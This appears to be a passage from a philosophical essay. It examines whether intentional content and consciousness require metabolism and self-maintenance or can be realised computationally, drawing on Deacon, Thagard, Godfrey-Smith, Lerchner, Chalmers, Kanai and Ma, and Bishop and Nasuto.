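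The simulated bacterium does no work to maintain itself. Whether its information has value in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense depends on whether the system is the simulated cell or the laptop running it. Scrambling the correlation between the cell's receptors and the sugar makes the cell starve sooner, as happened to the simulated forager, but doesn't change how long the laptop lasts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert based viability on the entropy of physical systems, so the laptop seems the better choice. Friston's pairing of internal with external states requires only the right statistics, so it might apply to the laptop's memory, but it also applies to some pendulums.

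Suppose, however, that the laptop deletes any simulated cell that runs out of simulated food. A pattern in real memory would then persist because of what it does. A LessWrong essay, *questioning computationalism*, discusses Daniel Dennett's similar idea, inspired by Deacon, that neurons have to work for their food and that this may be essential for intelligence. The essay's first response is that programmers can simulate competition, and have for decades with genetic algorithms. That is a good answer to the question of how to produce intelligent behaviour, but simulated competition does not give the cell an end in Deacon's sense, because the cell does nothing to make or repair the memory it depends on.

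The robot does real work and switches between actions to keep itself running. But if its battery goes flat, it can sit in a cupboard for a year and start again when someone plugs it in, whereas a starved bacterium decays. The robot also makes none of its own parts. On theories of closure, it therefore has no norms of its own, and its charging serves its owner.

Yet the robot may have a better claim to content than either cell. Suppose it has explored the house and stored a map, which it uses to plan routes, decide when to turn back and tell its owner where it is. If someone moves the charger, the robot arrives at the wrong place, searches, and corrects the map. One inner state guides several activities and changes when they fail. The bacterium that swam towards a useless sweetener had no such state. No engineer told the robot where the charger was, and on Dretske's later theory, learning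 can give a state the function of indicating something. The map's intentionality may therefore not be merely derived, even though engineers designed the robot to make maps. If so, a system may have ends or states that can be mistaken without having both, and neither would show that the robot feels anything.

### Thagard on energy

Thagard (2022) raises another objection to substrate independence in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*. He argues that real systems need energy to process information, and that which energy they can use depends on what they are made of. He infers that the processing depends on the material too, and that substrate independence is therefore false.

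Thagard supports the premises with evidence from biology and engineering. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses around 20 per cent of its energy. A larger brain needs more food, and time to find it is limited. Following the primatologist Richard Wrangham, Thagard suggests that cooking, which makes food easier to digest, allowed the human brain to grow about 1.5 million years ago. Theories that treat the mind as a Turing machine, a mathematical device with an endless tape and no power supply, leave out such limits.

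Thagard acknowledges that the argument isn't strictly deductive, since "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next, and concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases. A greater difficulty is that something can depend on having some material without depending on a particular one. Ships need a material substrate, for example, but it can be wood or steel. One of Thagard's own examples is IBM's TrueNorth chip, which has a million artificial neurons and performs 46 billion synaptic operations a second on 70 milliwatts, or about 1.5 trillionths of a joule per operation. The chip shows that energy matters to engineers, but also that they can imitate some of the brain's energy efficiency in silicon.

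The argument does show that energy limits which minds are likely to evolve and which machines are worth building, but not that minds need metabolism. For Deacon, what matters is whether a system uses energy to make its own parts. A data centre uses vastly more energy than a bacterium, but uses none of it to make its own chips. Thagard allows that some future simulations might be conscious, but finds it equally plausible that they will not be, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet". Poczobut uses Thagard's sentence as an epigraph for *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of substrate?").

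### Godfrey-Smith on metabolism

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016) makes a more specific case for the importance of living matter. Cells work in water at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. At this scale, he explains, water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, with more force than the cell's working parts can exert. A cell gets things done by biasing this random motion, so that many small movements add up to a useful result. Such processes may be possible only at this scale, since nothing in a dry machine the size of a mill moves and rearranges itself without a push.

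Godfrey-Smith does not reject functionalism. Two systems can do the same thing when described coarsely, such as adding numbers or playing chess, and very different things when described in detail. If subjective experience depends on fine-grained activities like those of metabolism, it still depends on what a system does. Multiple realisability would then be true in principle, but in practice few materials could do what experience requires.

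Godfrey-Smith points out that simple models of early life use imaginary chemistry, in which each molecule has only one or two effects, whereas real molecules have many side reactions. Life may have begun when a complex, disorderly chemical system became more orderly, rather than when a few simple reactions joined together. In that case, far fewer sets of molecules could form an autogen than its simple design suggests.

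The same facts weaken an old argument against materialism. Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and finding only parts pushing one another, with nothing to explain perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that an enlarged cell would look more like a storm than a mill, so intuitions about mills are a poor guide to living matter. He acknowledges that this does not explain perception. He also calls a bacterium's sensing and responding only "proto-cognitive", which does not imply that it has beliefs or experiences.

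In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith fails to explain life by physics, proto-cognition by life, or experience by metabolism, largely because of what metabolism is like and how it divides into modules. *Minds, machines, and molecules* (2020) accepts Godfrey-Smith's criteria for the sake of argument, but concludes that Brownian computers, which compute using the random movements of molecules, might be candidates for sentience because they resemble metabolism in their scale, setting and randomness. But a Brownian computer need not make its own parts, so it can work at the scale of a cell without maintaining itself. A theorist who regards metabolism as essential therefore has to say whether scale or self-maintenance matters for experience.

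### Whether consciousness depends on life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which links consciousness to the self-maintaining activity of living things. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely along current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. This view conflicts with computational functionalism but not with multiple realisability, because an artificial system could become lifelike in unfamiliar materials.

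The philosopher Ned Block asked in the title of a 2025 paper whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. Ma and Kanai (2026) explain in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that Block contrasts the computational role of a state with the biological material that realises it, and argues that introspection cannot settle which of them is crucial for consciousness. A person in pain is in a state that plays a certain role, such as making them protect an injury, and a certain electrochemical process is also occurring in their brain. Everyone who can report on pain from experience has both, so their reports cannot show which one is crucial. Block's point counts equally against people who feel sure that silicon could be conscious and those who feel sure that it could not.

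Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that most proposed links between life and consciousness leave open whether machines could be conscious. Even if consciousness evolved because it helps animals to regulate their bodies, machines might still have it, just as aeroplanes can fly although flight evolved in animals. Saad suggests that the crucial question is whether the laws of nature, at least, require any conscious being to have biological states. Even if they do, we could not tell whether this rules out consciousness in the synthetic cell without deciding whether the cell's states count as biological.

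None of these arguments is about content. A person could consistently hold that a chess computer has states about the positions of its pieces but no experience, or that a newborn feels pain but has no beliefs.

### Lerchner's argument from the mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose paper states a personal view, argues that computational functionalism is mistaken whatever the right theory of consciousness turns out to be. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, starts from the standard account of how a physical system implements a computation. Suppose that the laws of physics take a machine from state p to state p′, and that the rules of a computation lead from abstract state A to abstract state A′. The machine implements this step if a mapping f connects them:

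f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

In an adding machine, for example, p might be a pattern of voltages that stands for 2 + 3, and p′ a pattern that stands for 5. Lerchner asks where A and f come from, since nothing in the voltages themselves refers to numbers. On Lerchner's view, A is a concept, which exists only in a living thinker. People form the concept of red by experiencing many red things and extracting what they have in common. They then choose physical tokens to stand for their concepts, and f is this choice. Lerchner calls the person who makes it the mapmaker, because "observer" sounds too passive.

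Lerchner distinguishes discretisation from alphabetisation to answer a possible objection that digital machines already have distinct states without anyone's help. Discretisation is a physical process, as when a transistor settles near 5 volts and stays there despite small disturbances. Alphabetisation is assigning a range of voltages to a symbol such as "1". A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker has assigned both values to the same symbol.

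Even a fixed series of stable voltages does not determine what a machine computes. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series might be a melody, the same melody backwards or a list of stock prices. Lerchner concludes that computation is a description of a physical process, not part of it. Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner instead puts physics first, then consciousness, then concepts and finally computation. If computation requires a conscious mapmaker, computation cannot have produced the first mapmaker.

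Lerchner therefore distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it, which requires the physical process itself. A graphics processor that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. Adding cameras and motors does not turn simulation into instantiation, because a robot's controller still works on numbers whose coding people have chosen. Lerchner calls the contrary belief the transduction fallacy. Lerchner accepts that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program, and so accepts multiple realisability while rejecting the other two claims.

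The argument concerns consciousness far more than content. Lerchner grants that a robot with sensors can connect its internal symbols to things outside it, and denies only that this gives the symbols any felt meaning. He says the robot has no concepts, but only because he defines a concept as something extracted from experience. Even if the argument succeeds, the robot's map could still be about the charger, and could be wrong about it.

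### Whether the argument explains the mapmaker

For Lerchner, the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states, rather than a little person inside the head who reads symbols. Lerchner holds that experience arises directly from certain thermodynamic organisations and is "a given" for a living mapmaker.

Lerchner does not say which organisations these are, or how filtering produces a concept. A bacterium's metabolism also filters its surroundings, since its receptors bind some molecules and not others, but this does not show that the bacterium has a concept of sugar. The steps from chemistry to ends, norms and content were attempts to explain how concepts arise, and the step to content remains the least secure. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's argument in full but finds that it does not fully specify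 the mapmaker's closure as a self-producing system. Adding closure would describe what kind of physical system a mapmaker is, but it would not explain why people have concepts, since bacteria have closure too.

Lerchner can argue against one theory of consciousness without supplying another, and can safely assume that people are able to assign symbols. But the appeal to metabolism creates a difficulty. If metabolism can sort the environment into discrete states without a mapmaker, then physical processes can do at least some of this sorting by themselves, and Lerchner needs to explain why circuits cannot. Answering that metabolism gives rise to experience and circuits do not would assume the conclusion.

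A similar problem affects Lerchner's remark that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. A neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can reply that the neuron's activity is part of what the pain physically is, but a functionalist can say the same about the gate's activity in a suitably organised machine. Lerchner also cites *The Blind Spot* to support the claim that computation comes after consciousness, which resembles Husserl's claim about physics. The same reply applies, since a process need not depend on the people who describe it.

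### Implementation as causal structure

Lerchner's melody example is related to an argument Putnam published in 1988, after he had abandoned computational functionalism. Putnam argued that, under a suitable mapping, every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton (a device with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them).

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if it has the right causal structure, so that it would also have changed in the right way if its inputs had been different. A traffic-light controller with three states, green, amber and red, and a button for pedestrians meets this condition. It needs six rules, one for each state with the button pressed and one for each state without. Someone could record the physical states a rock passes through as it warms in the sun and label them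 afterwards to match one minute of the lights' changes. But the rock fails the condition under any labelling, because nothing one could do to it corresponds to pressing the button.

Ma and Kanai develop this into a reply to Lerchner. They agree that labels depend on an observer, and that no theory should base consciousness on them. But investigators also choose which parts and variables to study, and these choices can turn out to be wrong. For example, the claim that the third voltage in a series controls the fourth makes a prediction about what will happen if someone alters the third, and that prediction may fail, whereas calling the series a melody or a list of prices makes no such prediction.

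Kanai and Ma use a mathematical definition to show how a system's own behaviour can group its states. Let δ*(x, w) be the state that a machine reaches from state x after a series of inputs w, and let o be its output. Two states x and y count as the same functional state if

o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every possible series w.

Suppose a ticket gate opens after two coins. After one coin, the gate could be in any of countless slightly different physical states. These states belong together because the same future coins would have the same effects from any of them. Likewise, if 2.0 and 2.1 volts never lead to different outputs, they belong together without anybody having to assign them to one symbol. This is a good but incomplete answer to Lerchner's claim that only a mapmaker can treat different physical states as the same. As Kanai and Ma acknowledge, somebody still has to decide what counts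 as an input and an output.

The definition also treats a complicated mechanism and a lookup table as equivalent if they respond identically to every series of inputs. Kanai and Ma therefore also require the internal parts to respond in the same way when someone interferes with them. They then prove that if consciousness depends only on this richer causal organisation, any system that shares the organisation shares the consciousness. They point out that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it shows that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. If energy flow or distance from equilibrium turns out to matter, a candidate for consciousness must have that as well.

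Only some properties survive simulation. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, but a simulated chloroplast makes no glucose. Ends, in Deacon's sense, are more like glucose, because rebuilding a shell takes molecules. Ma and Kanai leave open which kind of property consciousness is. Content might be more like addition, since the same map could guide a robot whether it was stored as electric charges or as holes in a card. But causal structure alone doesn't determine content, so the disjunction problem remains even if computation belongs to the machine itself. If the ticket gate also accepts metal discs of the same size and weight as coins, its functional states don't determine whether it represents coins or any metal disc of that size and weight.

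Philosophers of cognitive science are having a similar dispute. Frances Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, rejects Michael Kirchhoff's argument that computational models cannot be literally true of real systems. Kirchhoff replies, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, that she confuses the model with the system. Chalmers's condition gives Egan some support, because whether a system would respond correctly to other inputs is a fact about the system.

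### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers also argued that consciousness depends on organisation. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons, one by one, with silicon chips that respond to signals in the same way, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness faded along the way, the person would at some point see only dull pink but sincerely report bright red. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so badly wrong about their own experience, and concluded that consciousness would probably survive the replacement.

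Lerchner objects that the chips copy only the electrical signals. A mechanical heart pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a real heart does, and neurons likewise have many chemical effects on the rest of the body. This is a fair objection to simple chips, but Chalmers could stipulate that the replacements also reproduce every relevant chemical influence. Godfrey-Smith's work gives reason to doubt that many materials could do so. Lerchner says that the loss of experience would not be mysterious, because the surgeons would have removed what it depends on. But this does not explain what the person would experience with half the neurons replaced.

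The thought experiment also does not prove Chalmers's conclusion. People can be wrong about what they experience. For example, many believe they see colour equally well across their whole field of view, though colour vision is much poorer at the edges. A gradual loss of experience that nobody noticed would be strange, but that is only moderate evidence against it.

Content seems more likely to survive than consciousness. If the person still says that the harbour has frozen, leaves the boat at home and warns friends, all the reasons for attributing the belief remain. Even a theory based on self-maintenance is compatible with this, because the person still has a body to feed and protect. The chips do not rebuild themselves, but neither does an artificial hip, which still helps its owner walk. Such a theory would give grounds to deny the belief only when the surgeons had replaced so much of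 the body that nothing living depended on the belief.

### Closure and physical identity

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner's conclusion and supply more of the missing account of the mapmaker. They say a system instantiates a process only if it is that same physical process, which for consciousness they think is metabolic self-production. They object that functionalists such as Kanai still need a mapmaker, because "the right causal organisation" is an abstract type that many systems could share, and somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. But metabolism is also a type. Bacteria and whales share it, although their chemistry differs in many details. If belonging to a type required a mapmaker, nothing could have had a metabolism before there were people to classify it.

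Bishop and Nasuto also rely on Rosen's idea that an organism produces every efficient cause within it. The mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie proved that this kind of closure is all or nothing, and they infer that no gradual addition of mechanical parts could produce it. This does not follow, because adding parts one at a time can produce an all-or-nothing property, as when the last piece of wire completes an electric circuit. The theorem also concerns a mathematical model of organisms, so it cannot by itself establish that consciousness requires closure.

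The philosopher Ron Chrisley has made a more limited objection to arguments of this kind. Even if computation is not enough for consciousness, it might be an essential part of a combination that is. Similarly, driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, but the car can still contribute to a win. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes cause everything that happens and that calling them computational adds nothing. That would be true if a computation were only a label, but if it is a causal structure, as Chalmers holds, it explains why a ticket gate made of gears and one made of transistors both open after the second coin.

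Metabolic closure is also unlikely to be enough for consciousness, since bacteria have it. Bishop and Nasuto could accept that bacteria are conscious, as some philosophers do. Otherwise they must say what else a conscious animal has, and part of the answer may be that its nervous system is organised in a way a machine could share.
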